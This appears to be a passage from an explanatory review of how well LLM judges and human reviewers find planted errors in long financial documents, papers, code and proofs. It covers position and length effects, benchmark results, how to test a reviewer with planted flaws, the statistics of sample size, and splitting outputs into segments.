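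The third experiment comes from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), for which He, Gu and colleagues built FinED-Bench. This test has 4,123 errors planted in 973 financial documents, which are mostly in Chinese and average roughly 4,000 words. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and five finance experts removed the unsuitable ones. A judge had to list every error, quote the faulty sentence and choose the error's type from a list of 15.

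The researchers divided each document into thirds and scored nine models on each. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 22.7 in the first third, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 in the last. Six of the nine did worst in the middle, and seven did best at the end, though often by a small margin. GPT-3.5-turbo did best in the middle, with scores of 1.6, 11.1 and 3.6. When the researchers turned off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, it did worst at the beginning, with scores of 9.3, 12.0 and 16.8, so a position effect can depend on a model's settings as well as on the model.

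These scores are weaker evidence than those from the other two experiments. The paper does not name the measure behind them. It can't be recall over the whole benchmark, because Qwen3-14B's overall recall of 37.5% would then be higher than its recall in every third, which is impossible. The researchers also didn't move the same error between thirds, so the errors in the middle may have been harder to find. Some errors are conflicts between distant paragraphs, so they have no single position.

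| Experiment | Text | Judge's task | Position varied on purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens | Prefer the sound copy | Yes | GPT-4o worst in the middle, classifier best near the end |
| Sovrano and colleagues | Code files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters | Copy out one faulty line | Yes | Worst near the end of large files |
| He, Gu and colleagues | Financial documents | List all errors and their types | No | Six of nine models worst in the middle |

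Length probably doesn't explain why the first two experiments disagree. A file of 25,000 characters is roughly 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, within the range Huang and colleagues tested. The choice of model doesn't easily explain it either, because both experiments included a version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better at the end than in the middle when choosing between two pieces of prose, but not when looking for a faulty line of code. The kind of text or the task probably accounts for at least part of the difference, but neither experiment varied these.

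### Longer documents

The evidence that length lowers recall is more consistent, though the effect is not universal. Huang and colleagues' test is the best controlled because it used the same instructions and the same kinds of error at every length. GPT-4o got worse as length increased, while the classifier's performance stayed roughly steady.

In FinED-Bench, models scored much lower on the longest types of document. The score was *F1*, 2PR / (P + R), which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and is high only when both are high. The best model's F1 was about 60% on industry research reports, which are among the shortest documents. It was 17% on company bylaws, 15% on stock-listing prospectuses and 10% on bond prospectuses, which are the longest.

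But different types of document also contained different errors, so part of the drop may be due to the type of flaw. The researchers planted conflicting clauses and wrong legal references in contracts, for example, and wrong dates, units and calculations in research reports. Regulatory documents don't fit the trend, with a best F1 of 50%. He, Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had seen much of the same regulatory text in training.

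*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper drop in detection, but the result is weak evidence about the effect of length. The study planted three errors in each of a set of academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Gemini found 18 of 30 errors in two small batches of papers but only 4 of 144 in the large-scale test, where it also reported phrases, such as "telepathic squirrel", that appeared in none of the papers.

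But that test used six batches of eight papers, and the model found 15 of 21 errors in one of the small batches, which had seven papers. One extra paper is unlikely to have caused such a fall. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve them. The result is still a useful warning, because the model gave page numbers and quotations for its invented findings, as it did for its real ones, so a reader could not have told from the report alone that something had gone wrong.

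### Students and judges on the same kind of document

He, Gu and colleagues also had two second-year finance students review 100 randomly chosen documents from FinED-Bench. The table compares their average results with those of GPT-4o, the best model on the full benchmark. *General* errors include impossible dates such as 30 February. *Financial knowledge* errors include misused terms, and *financial reasoning* errors include inconsistent figures and totals that don't add up.

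| Kind of error | Students' precision | Students' recall | GPT-4o's precision | GPT-4o's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 83% | 61% | 39% | 79% |
| Financial knowledge | 85% | 45% | 43% | 52% |
| Financial reasoning | 85% | 44% | 28% | 57% |

The students raised few false alarms but missed between 39% and 56% of the errors, depending on the kind. GPT-4o found more errors of every kind but also raised many more objections that didn't count as correct. It made roughly two to three wrong objections for every right one on financial reasoning, whereas more than four in five of the students' objections were right.

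The comparison is rough. It used only two students, and experienced auditors might do better. The scoring also makes GPT-4o's objections look worse than they were. In one case, GPT-4o flagged a real error, a capacity given in "square meters per day", but called it a formatting error rather than a wrong unit, so the objection counted as wrong.

A judge may also find real errors that nobody planted. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 on 50 research papers and judged 136 of its 196 objections to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. A test that credits only planted errors would have counted all 136 as false alarms. FinED-Bench may therefore understate the precision of both judges and students.

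### Errors in long chains of reasoning

Before answering, many current models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought*, which can run to thousands of words. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built a test called DeltaBench from 1,236 of these chains, averaging 4,418 tokens, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They divided the chains into sections, 16 on average, and people with graduate degrees marked which sections contained errors. A judge must find every faulty section, so DeltaBench also measures whether judges catch errors after the first, unlike tests that score only the first error.

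The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, with a precision of 37%. Judges' scores were markedly lower on reasoning chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

The study also tested *process reward models*, which score the sections of a chain one after another. Their performance changed less with length, which fits the idea that judges have trouble with long inputs. But the best of them had an F1 of only 29%, compared with 41% for GPT-4-turbo, and a judge that finds few errors in short chains has less room to get worse on long ones. Long chains may also come from harder problems and contain subtler errors, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.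 He, Li and colleagues don't report recall by position.

The older ProcessBench test doesn't fill that gap, because its solutions are not long chains of this kind and it scores only the first error.

Judges may also give less weight to late errors that they do see. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested this by adding false statements before or after a chain of reasoning and recording how often a judge accepted the answer. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with the original chains, 39.2% when the false statements came after the chain, and 18.4% when they came before it. Qwen3-8B was also more lenient towards late errors, accepting 86% of answers with false statements at the end and 61% with the same statements at the beginning.

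The paper's explanation is that an error at the start discredits everything after it, which would be sensible if later steps depended on the error. The experiment measured judges' verdicts on the answer, not whether they detected the error, so a judge may have detected a late falsehood but treated it as unimportant. Someone who needs a list of flaws can't tell from an accept-or-reject verdict whether the judge missed a flaw or discounted it.

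### Flaws that judges miss until told to check

Automated judges miss some flaws for reasons that have little to do with depth. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, after checking that a reader could detect each one from the paper itself. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. They found 22.2% when they were also told to verify the paper's claims, including by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results and tables and checking statements about figures against the figures.

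The models and the errors were the same under both prompts, so the models could find some errors that they otherwise missed. When asked for a review, a model may write what reviews usually contain, such as a summary, some strengths and a few general weaknesses, without checking one number against another. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

Even with the verification prompt, 78% of the planted errors went undetected. The prompt named the kinds of check that would expose many of them, and a user who doesn't know what is wrong with a report can't tailor a prompt so well. Alharbi used the prompt only on papers with planted errors, so the study doesn't show how many extra false alarms the prompt would cause on sound papers.

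The models also missed errors near the start of a paper. Alharbi created numerical contradictions by changing a number in the abstract or introduction so that it no longer matched the results or a table. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen found between 1% and 3% of these contradictions, and Pixtral found between 20% and 36%. Neither model found any of the trends that Alharbi had reversed, for example by writing that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Pixtral did find about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08.

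In Alharbi's tests, the models' odds of finding an error were about 1.5 times as high when they reviewed only the text as when they also saw the figures. The figures may have distracted the models or taken up room in the input, but Alharbi didn't test why.

Another experiment suggests that the method of review can matter more than the size of the model. *ProReviewer* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to look for evidence in a paper as it writes the review, and tested it on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. It found only 27% of the errors, but the best of three systems that used a model about 50 times as large, without special training, found even fewer, at 21%. Training alone doesn't explain the difference, since other review systems built by training the same small model found between 2% and 17%.

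### Possible causes

Alharbi's experiment directly tested one cause of missed flaws, which is that the judge skips a check it can do. The evidence for other causes is less direct.

Judges may have trouble using all of a long input. In 2023, researchers found that models were worse at looking up facts in the middle of a long text than at either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Those models are now outdated, and looking up a fact is easier than finding an error because the model is told what to look for. Huang and colleagues link GPT-4o's weakness in the middle to that finding, but their experiment measured only the model's choices, not what it attended to.

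Researchers tested whether training on long texts helps judges. They sorted 30,000 pairs of answers into four groups by length, trained judges on each group, and tested all the judges on long answers. Generative judges tended to be more accurate after training on longer texts, while the length of the training texts made little difference to classifiers' accuracy. Some of generative judges' difficulty with long answers may therefore come from a lack of suitable training rather than a fixed limit. The experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether such training also removes their weakness in the middle of long texts.

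He, Gu and colleagues offer an explanation from psychology. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and the end of a document is also closest to where the model starts its answer. They didn't test this, and Sovrano and colleagues' results count against it as a general rule. In that experiment, the models did worst at the end of the file, even though the file came last in the prompt and its end was right next to the model's answer.

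Another guess concerns the training of classifiers, which learn from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one better than the other. The instruction comes first and is identical in both texts, so all the differences come after it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns to concentrate on the later part of the text. This would explain why it pays little attention to the instruction, but less clearly why it favours the end of the answer over the beginning, because two answers can differ from their first sentence. Researchers could test this by training one classifier on pairs that differ early in the answer and another on pairs that differ late, then planting the same errors early and late in the answers each one judges. Huang and colleagues varied the length of the training texts but not the place where they differed.

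Sovrano and colleagues propose that the models they tested had learned where vulnerabilities usually are. In the real files they collected, most vulnerabilities were in the first 10,000 characters, and the models' wrong answers in the largest files clustered in the same region. A model could learn this pattern from its training data and use it as a shortcut. The match fits this explanation, but it would look much the same if the models stopped at the first suspicious line.

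Judges may miss flaws because they stop early, though none of these studies isolated this cause. A judge may write a few objections, reach the length of a typical review and finish, whatever the rest of the text contains. The single-answer format in Sovrano and colleagues' experiment would encourage this, and an instruction to list everything should discourage it. But the models in FinED-Bench missed many errors even when told to list them all, so stopping early can't be the only problem. A direct test would give the same judge the same documents twice, asking once for the most serious flaw and once for all flaws. It would then compare how much recall improves for flaws near the beginning of the documents and for those near the end.

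If long inputs are the main difficulty, splitting a text into shorter parts should help. Splitting raised recall in Sovrano and colleagues' experiment, but it generally lowered the combined score in FinED-Bench.

In mathematics, a judge may also accept the reasoning because the final answer is right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites earlier work that found judges doing this, and describes a test for it. The test changes a number between 40% and 70% of the way through a solution and leaves the correct answer in place. A judge that reads only the first and last steps, or checks only the answer, would miss the change. If judges do take this shortcut, they could miss flaws in the middle of a solution that ends correctly, which would look like a position effect even if they could read every part of the text equally well.

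### Newer models

The best evidence on more recent models comes from FIND, a test by Lovering and colleagues. Finance experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 long documents, such as a total that doesn't match the rows of its table or a reference to the wrong table. The median document has 35,000 tokens, or about 60 pages, and a quarter have more than 78,000 tokens. The judge has to list every inconsistency it finds. GPT-5, the best model in the original paper, found 64% of the inserted ones. Kensho, the company where most of the researchers work, reported in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) that the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%.

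| Document type | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |

The gap between the shortest and longest document types shrank from 44 percentage points with GPT-5 to 32 with GPT-5.5. Length doesn't fully explain the gap. Both models did slightly better on company filings than on the reports about bond sales, even though the filings are about five times as long. The books and bond disclosures also contain more structural inconsistencies, such as wrong cross-references, which Kensho lists among models' remaining weaknesses. Such inconsistencies make up 33 of 75 cases in books and 25 of 75 in bond disclosures, compared with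 14 of 75 in labour reports.

FIND says less about position, because the passages that reveal an inconsistency are on average 30% of the way through the document, and most are in the first half. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Kensho also names evidence that appears late as a remaining weakness, but gives no figures. The experts didn't move the same inconsistency to different places, so late cases may also differ from early ones in type or document length.

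GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, the model tested in the October round of First Proof. No one appears to have published a repeat of any of the three position experiments with the strongest models of late 2026. It is therefore unknown whether those models still find fewer flaws in some parts of a text than in others and, if so, whether they miss more in the middle or at the end. The rise from 64% to 76% doesn't show this either, because a judge can get better at finding flaws in every part of a document and still miss the most in its last pages.

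## Testing a reviewer with planted flaws

A team can measure where its own reviewer misses flaws by planting flaws at known places in outputs it believes are sound, then counting how many the reviewer finds at each depth. Published experiments can't replace this test, because the effect of position varies with the reviewer, the task and the kind of text. The method works for both human reviewers and AI judges. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which plants contradictions in scientific papers, says that planting errors lets testers control the type and severity of each one and prevents a judge with internet access from looking up the answer.

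### The procedure

1. Collect outputs of the kind the reviewer normally checks, in at least two lengths, that experts have read and believe to be sound.
2. List the types of flaw that would do the most harm, and write several of each type, from subtle to obvious.
3. Plant each flaw near the beginning, middle and end of outputs of each length, in separate copies. Record the altered passage and any other passage that it now contradicts.
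4. Keep some copies free of planted flaws as controls.
5. Mix the copies into the reviewer's ordinary work, with the ordinary instructions. Give each person only one copy of any output, and start a new session for each copy that a judge reviews.
6. Count a flaw as found only if the reviewer points to the right passage and explains what is wrong with it.
7. Withdraw the altered copies afterwards, so that nobody acts on a planted flaw.

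The controls show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of short hardware designs, one correct and one faulty in each pair. The models rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than 2% of the faulty designs, but it also rejected 59% of the correct ones.

The same study shows why rejecting a faulty design shouldn't count as finding its flaw. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but named the real defect in only 41% of them. In 15 other responses, a model gave its verdict first and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Asking for the explanation before the verdict fixed all 15, so testers should keep the answer format the same throughout a test.

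Matching objections to planted flaws takes time, so many testers give this job to another model. That model's mistakes can distort the result. For example, if it accepts vague objections more readily for early flaws, the test will show a position effect that doesn't exist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which significance tests on uncorrected model scores produced too many false findings, even when the model agreed closely with human raters. Testers can correct the estimate by having people score a random sample of the same cases, at least 15 and preferably more, and adjusting for the disagreements between the people and the model.

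Testers also have to decide how many flaws to put in each copy. One flaw per copy gives the clearest result, because a reviewer who finds a serious flaw may stop looking for others. In the 1998 *British Medical Journal* trial, no reviewer found more than five of the eight planted weaknesses, according to *The Peer Review Process*. But using one flaw per copy requires many more reviews. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes a compromise, with 12 errors for each paper spread over three copies. Whether a reviewer found a given error did not measurably depend on how severe the other errors in that copy were. Every copy had more than one error, so the study couldn't test whether the presence of other errors mattered.

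### Moving one flaw or planting different ones

The cleanest test of a position effect is to move the same flaw between positions, but this works only for flaws that make sense anywhere, such as a false statement or a wrong unit. Huang and colleagues left mathematical reasoning out of their position test because an inserted error would have disrupted the logic of the solution. A tester also can't move a wrong step in a proof from page 30 to page 3, because it would then come before the results it uses and would no longer be the same flaw.

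Planting different flaws at different depths covers more of the types that matter, but the later flaws may be harder to find for reasons other than depth. Testers can reduce this problem by writing flaws in matched sets and assigning them to positions at random. They can also rotate the flaws so that, with three movable flaws and three copies of a report, each flaw appears once in each third. A cross-segment flaw needs separate treatment because it has two positions, and the distance between them may matter more than the depth of either.

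An inserted sentence may also stand out because of its style. Inserting sound counterparts of the false sentences, as Huang and colleagues did, helps measure this, even when a reviewer sees only one copy. If the reviewer objects to 60% of the false insertions and 20% of the sound ones, the reviewer probably objected to some of the false ones only because they read oddly.

Instead of planting artificial flaws, testers can use real errors that authors later corrected. A team that keeps old versions of its reports or code can use the version before a correction as the flawed sample and the version after it as the control. Public collections are harder to use because, as Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS*, notes on withdrawn papers often don't specify the error, and those papers may contain others. Corrected errors are also a biased sample, because they exclude flaws that nobody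 noticed.

### A worked example: FLAWS

Xi and colleagues built their benchmark, FLAWS, from 623 peer-reviewed machine learning papers recent enough that the tested models had probably not seen them in training. They had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, list the main claims of each paper and then write an error to undermine each claim. The models could alter several passages to keep the paper coherent.

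One of the papers studied reviewers who collude by bidding for each other's submissions. In the original, a bid doubled a reviewer's matching score for a paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid only added 0.1. This effect was too weak to support the paper's claim that colluders could get up to 30% of the papers they wanted. The new formula looks plausible, but a reader has to think about the size of typical scores to see the problem.

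Most of the generated errors did not survive the filters:

| Errors remaining after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Removing errors the model considered too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Removing errors whose original passage couldn't be matched | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removing errors the model found when it reviewed the paper | 1,560 | 632 |
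| Producing a readable PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Keeping one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

Five models then reviewed the 713 altered papers. Each could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and the researchers limited the length of the passages so that a model couldn't succeed by quoting the whole paper. An error counted as found if any returned passage matched a recorded one. The match could come from a second model's judgment or from a similarity score:

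S = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one passage into the other) / (words in the longer passage)

A score above 0.5 was enough, and the score allowed for one passage containing the other. The automatic scoring differed from the human judgment in only seven of the 253 cases where two annotators agreed.

GPT-5 did best, finding 39% of the errors within its ten passages, but its first choice was right only 9% of the time. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35%, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found between 20% and 23%. All five did worse on errors written by GPT-5 than on those written by Gemini. These models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

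The pipeline is a good model for a team's own test, with some changes. The last difficulty filter removed about half of the errors that reached it, so 39% is recall on errors selected to be hard. A team that wants to know its reviewer's ordinary recall should keep the easy flaws and label them as easy. It should also add controls, since FLAWS does not measure false alarms. Finally, it should require the reviewer to explain each flaw. Grok 4 got credit for finding the altered bidding formula because it quoted the right sentence, although the model that checked the match did not accept the match.

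### Separating position from length and type

Xi and colleagues used a regression to separate the skill of each reviewer from the difficulty of the errors each model had written. Their aim was to rank models, so the regression has no term for position. A team interested in deep flaws can fit a similar one:

logit P(found) = a + b·position + c·length + d·type

P(found) is the probability that the reviewer finds a given flaw, and logit P is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Using logit P keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

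- *a* sets the starting point: the log odds of finding a flaw of the reference type at the very beginning of an output of the reference length.
- *b* is the position effect. Position runs from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, so a negative b means that recall falls with depth.
- *c* is the length effect. Length could be the number of times the output doubles a reference length, such as 5,000 words.
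- *d* is the difference between one type of flaw and the reference type. With more than two types, each additional type has its own d.

Suppose a = 0.56, b = −0.91, c = −0.3, and d = −1.2 for a missing justification compared with a wrong figure. The reviewer then finds 60% of wrong figures in the middle of the first third of a 5,000-word report (position 1/6) and 45% in the middle of the last third (position 5/6). In a 20,000-word report, which is two doublings longer, it finds 31% of wrong figures at the later position and only 12% of missing justifications. Most of the gap between 60% and 12% comes from length and flaw type, but a team that saw only those two results might attribute all of it to position.

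The regression can separate these causes only if the test varies them independently. If all the missing justifications are at the end, no calculation can separate b from d. The formula also assumes that recall changes in one direction from start to end. A reviewer with recall of 60%, 40% and 60% in the three thirds would get a b close to zero, even though position clearly matters. Judges have often done worst in the middle, so it is safer to estimate a separate effect for each third. With enough data, a team can add a term for position multiplied by length to check whether the position effect grows in longer outputs.

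Flaws in the same report aren't fully independent evidence, because a confusing report makes all of its flaws harder to find. The analysis should therefore group results by report, and a test with 100 flaws spread across 50 reports is more informative than one with 100 flaws in five.

### How many flaws a test needs

Suppose recall really falls from 60% in the first third to 45% in the last. Testers usually plan for 5% significance and 80% power. As Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains, this means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. *Statistical primer* gives an approximate formula for the number needed in each group:

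n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.45, and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The numerator is about 3.89 and the denominator is 0.0225, so n is about 173. The team would need to plant about that many flaws in the first third and in the last, and as many again in the middle third if it also wants to compare that. A fall from 60% to 30% would need only about 42 per third, while a fall from 60% to 52.5% would need almost 700.

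Placing the same flaws in both positions can reduce the number needed. If the reviewer finds 20% of the flaws only when they are early and 5% only when they are late, about 85 flaws are enough, each reviewed twice. The number falls because some flaws are easy or hard to find wherever they appear. If finding a flaw in one position is unrelated to finding it in the other, the team still needs about 175.

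### What 30 flaws can show

If a team can plant only 30 flaws, it is better to put each flaw early in one copy of the output and late in another than to divide the flaws among the output's three thirds. Ten flaws per third would be too few for Arawjo's software, which reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The test then gives a rough estimate of recall at each depth. If the reviewer finds 18 of the 30 early flaws, the estimate is 60%. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single rate in small tests, runs from 42% to 75%. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches most flaws from one who catches few.

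To compare depths, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test. It uses only the flaws that the reviewer found in one place but not the other, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If the reviewer found ten flaws only when they were early and two only when they were late, the p-value is about 0.02, which is good evidence of a decline. With seven and two, it is about 0.11. Thirty flaws can therefore reveal a very large position effect, but a fall of 15 percentage points in the detection rate will usually look like chance.

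A small test is better at exposing blind spots. If 15 of 30 planted flaws are omitted justifications and the reviewer misses all 15, its recall for that type is probably below about 20%. Reading the missed flaws one by one may also suggest why the reviewer missed them, which an average would not show.

With an automated judge, the team can review each copy several times at little cost. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that models' answers to the same question usually vary enough that pairing and averaging repeated runs makes much smaller differences detectable. The gain may be smaller in reviewing, where verdicts may vary less. When Mahmud ran three models five times on each design, all five verdicts agreed for more than 90% of the designs. Repeated runs also don't add new flaws to the sample, which stays at 30 flaws even if each is reviewed ten times.

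The other option is to wait until three rounds of 30 new flaws have produced 90, about the number required by the more favourable paired calculation. The team has to decide on the number of rounds in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference looks significant increases the risk of a false finding. The reviewer also has to stay the same, which is hard to guarantee for a judge whose provider updates it.

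### How planted flaws mislead

Planted flaws are often easier to find than natural ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud could compare real faults in AI-written code with planted ones that changed a single operation. Across the 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because a swapped operator is a single visible oddity, while a model's own mistake is part of code that the model wrote to look right. A team that relies on planted flaws may therefore underestimate how many natural ones its reviewers miss.

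Easy flaws can also hide a position effect. If a reviewer finds 98% of them at every depth, the test can't show whether that reviewer would miss more of the harder flaws near the end. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a similar problem in tests of firearms examiners, who decide whether two bullets came from the same gun. Examiners' error rates on one company's tests were generally 1% or less. In a 2023 test with harder comparisons, they wrongly declared a match in 19% of their answers on three of the bullets. On a fourth bullet, from a completely different type of gun, 98% of examiners answered correctly, so that comparison barely distinguishes skilled examiners from unskilled ones.

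Selecting flaws for difficulty causes the opposite bias, as in FLAWS. A test with flaws at a range of difficulty levels, and a separate score for each level, avoids both problems better than a test tuned to produce a particular score.

Planted flaws also tend to be more local, because changing a number is easier than imitating a bad assumption that affects 20 pages. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 harder errors in ten psychology papers after models had found a first set too easily. Some were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. The seven errors that escaped every system tested were all deletions, so a test made up only of altered sentences would have missed this weakness. *Tricky²* (2026), which adds AI-written bugs to human programs, acknowledges that naturally occurring AI faults would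 be more realistic but that collecting them at scale isn't feasible.

The supposedly sound text may also contain flaws. Litvak's best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the planted errors but made 512 objections, and nobody checked how many of the others were right. Someone with expertise should read the objections to the controls before counting them as false alarms. Some planted flaws also turn out not to be flaws. Human checkers rejected 6 of 59 errors that Gemini had written for FLAWS. In Mahmud's original set of 120 pairs, six "faulty" designs were equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

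Finally, people who know they are being tested may look harder. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this can inflate accuracy in forensic laboratories. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* gives examples from chemistry, where laboratories may analyse a test sample several times but a routine sample only once. A reviewer who normally skims the last ten pages may read them carefully during a test, so the results would not show the position effect present in everyday work. Staff can agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen.

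The share of flawed copies can also reveal that reviewers are being tested. If half of the test reports contain a serious flaw and ordinary reports rarely do, reviewers will soon expect to find one. Scurich and Albright note that knowing how common a certain answer is can change how readily people give it. The prompt can have the same effect on a judge. An instruction to find "the error" implies that there is one, information the judge would not have when reviewing an ordinary report.

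## Splitting the output into segments

A reviewer who misses flaws in a long output may do better with one short piece at a time. The simplest way is to cut the output by size, for example every two pages or every 50 lines, and give the reviewer each segment as a separate task. Someone then checks each objection against the full output, and one confirmed flaw is enough to reject the whole output. Cutting by size doesn't require understanding the output, whereas splitting it by logical structure takes some analysis first.

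Segmentation also spreads the reviewer's effort more evenly. The last two pages get their own task, just as the first two do, so the reviewer can't stop after raising three objections on page 5.

### Showing the segment alone or in context

The reviewer can see either the segment alone or the whole output with an instruction to check one part of it. A reviewer who sees only page 28 of a report can't know that page 3 gives a different budget, while one who has the whole report can check page 3 but has to think of doing so.

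Showing the whole output with every segment has two drawbacks for automated judges. The input is as long as before and a late segment still comes late in it, so the judge may have the same trouble with that segment as it did without splitting. The judge also has to read more. If a report of 30,000 tokens is cut into 40 segments, a judge that sees each segment alone reads 30,000 tokens in total, while one that sees the whole report every time reads 1.2 million.

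The main experiments each used only one of these arrangements, so they don't show directly which works better.

### Halving a proof until a flaw turns up

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three ways of checking a proof several times. In all three, a single reported error was enough to reject the proof:

- *Repeated whole-proof checks.* The judge checks the entire proof n times, in separate runs.
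- *Fixed chunks.* The researchers cut the proof into chunks with a set maximum number of lines, and the judge checks each chunk once.
- *Progressive halving.* The judge checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. The process stops after any round that finds an error, and it doesn't cut pieces below a set size.

In n rounds, halving takes at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

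checks, which is 7 for three rounds and 15 for four. An obvious error can end the process after one check, so only proofs that keep passing get the closest reading.

Along with each part, the judge received the problem, the full proof, and instructions to check only that part and let minor, easily fixed slips pass.

The table shows how well GPT-5-mini judged 1,000 olympiad-level proofs that people had graded out of 7. Only proofs with full marks counted as sound. *Balanced F1* is 2AR / (A + R), where A is the share of sound proofs that the judge accepts and R is the share of flawed proofs that it rejects.

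| Method | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 66% | 92% | 0.77 |
| Halving, up to three rounds | 82% | 85% | 0.83 |

The 66% follows from the other two figures in its row. With halving, the judge accepted 18% of flawed proofs instead of 34%, but it rejected 15% of sound proofs instead of 8%. The test didn't measure whether the judge rejected flawed proofs for the right reason, so recall of the flaws themselves may be lower than 82%.

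Some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. The researchers read 70 objections to proofs that the graders had marked as sound. Of the 50 objections from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, 27 identified critical errors that the graders had missed, 15 identified minor errors, and 8 were nonsense. Of the 20 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 were nonsense. Halving therefore probably adds fewer false alarms than the table suggests when the judge is strong, but not when it is weak. But the researchers were assessing objections made by their own method, so they may have judged them generously.

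Much of the improvement came from checking more than once, and the main advantage of splitting was its lower cost:

| Method | GPT-5-mini: balanced F1 | Cost per proof | Qwen3-30B-A3B: balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-proof check | 0.78 | 0.6 cents | 0.52 | 0.1 cents |
| 12 whole-proof checks | 0.87 | 7.1 cents | 0.77 | 1.8 cents |
| Halving, up to three rounds | 0.85 | 1.4 cents | 0.79 | 0.5 cents |

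With GPT-5-mini, 12 whole-proof checks scored slightly higher than halving but cost five times as much. Fixed chunks give better evidence that a narrower focus itself helps. The judge examined each part of the proof only once, yet it did better than with a single whole-proof check when the chunks were small enough. However, results with fixed chunks varied more between sets of problems, and the method costs as much for a proof with an obvious error as for one with a subtle error.

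Taking a majority vote among repeated checks barely helped. If only one check in five notices a subtle error, the other four outvote it.

The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro revise its own proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad until a check accepted them. It scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with repeated whole-proof checks, and 22 with halving, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated checks. This is weak evidence, because there were only six problems and one accounts for most of the difference between 17 and 22. On another set of problems, the model sometimes turned correct solutions into wrong ones during revision, so false alarms can introduce errors as well as waste time if an author acts on them.

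Olympiad proofs are short. If the first round checked a 64-page proof whole and each later round halved the segments, they would still be 16 pages long in the third round. Getting down to single pages would take seven rounds and up to 127 checks. Nobody has shown that the method works as well at that scale.

### Code and financial documents in chunks

Sovrano and colleagues cut their 794 files with known vulnerabilities into blocks of up to 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters, without breaking any line. They showed judges each block alone and asked the same question they had asked about whole files. At the best block size for each model and kind of vulnerability, recall averaged 51%, up from 38% for whole files. The paper's headline gain of 37% is the average relative improvement, not a rise in percentage points.

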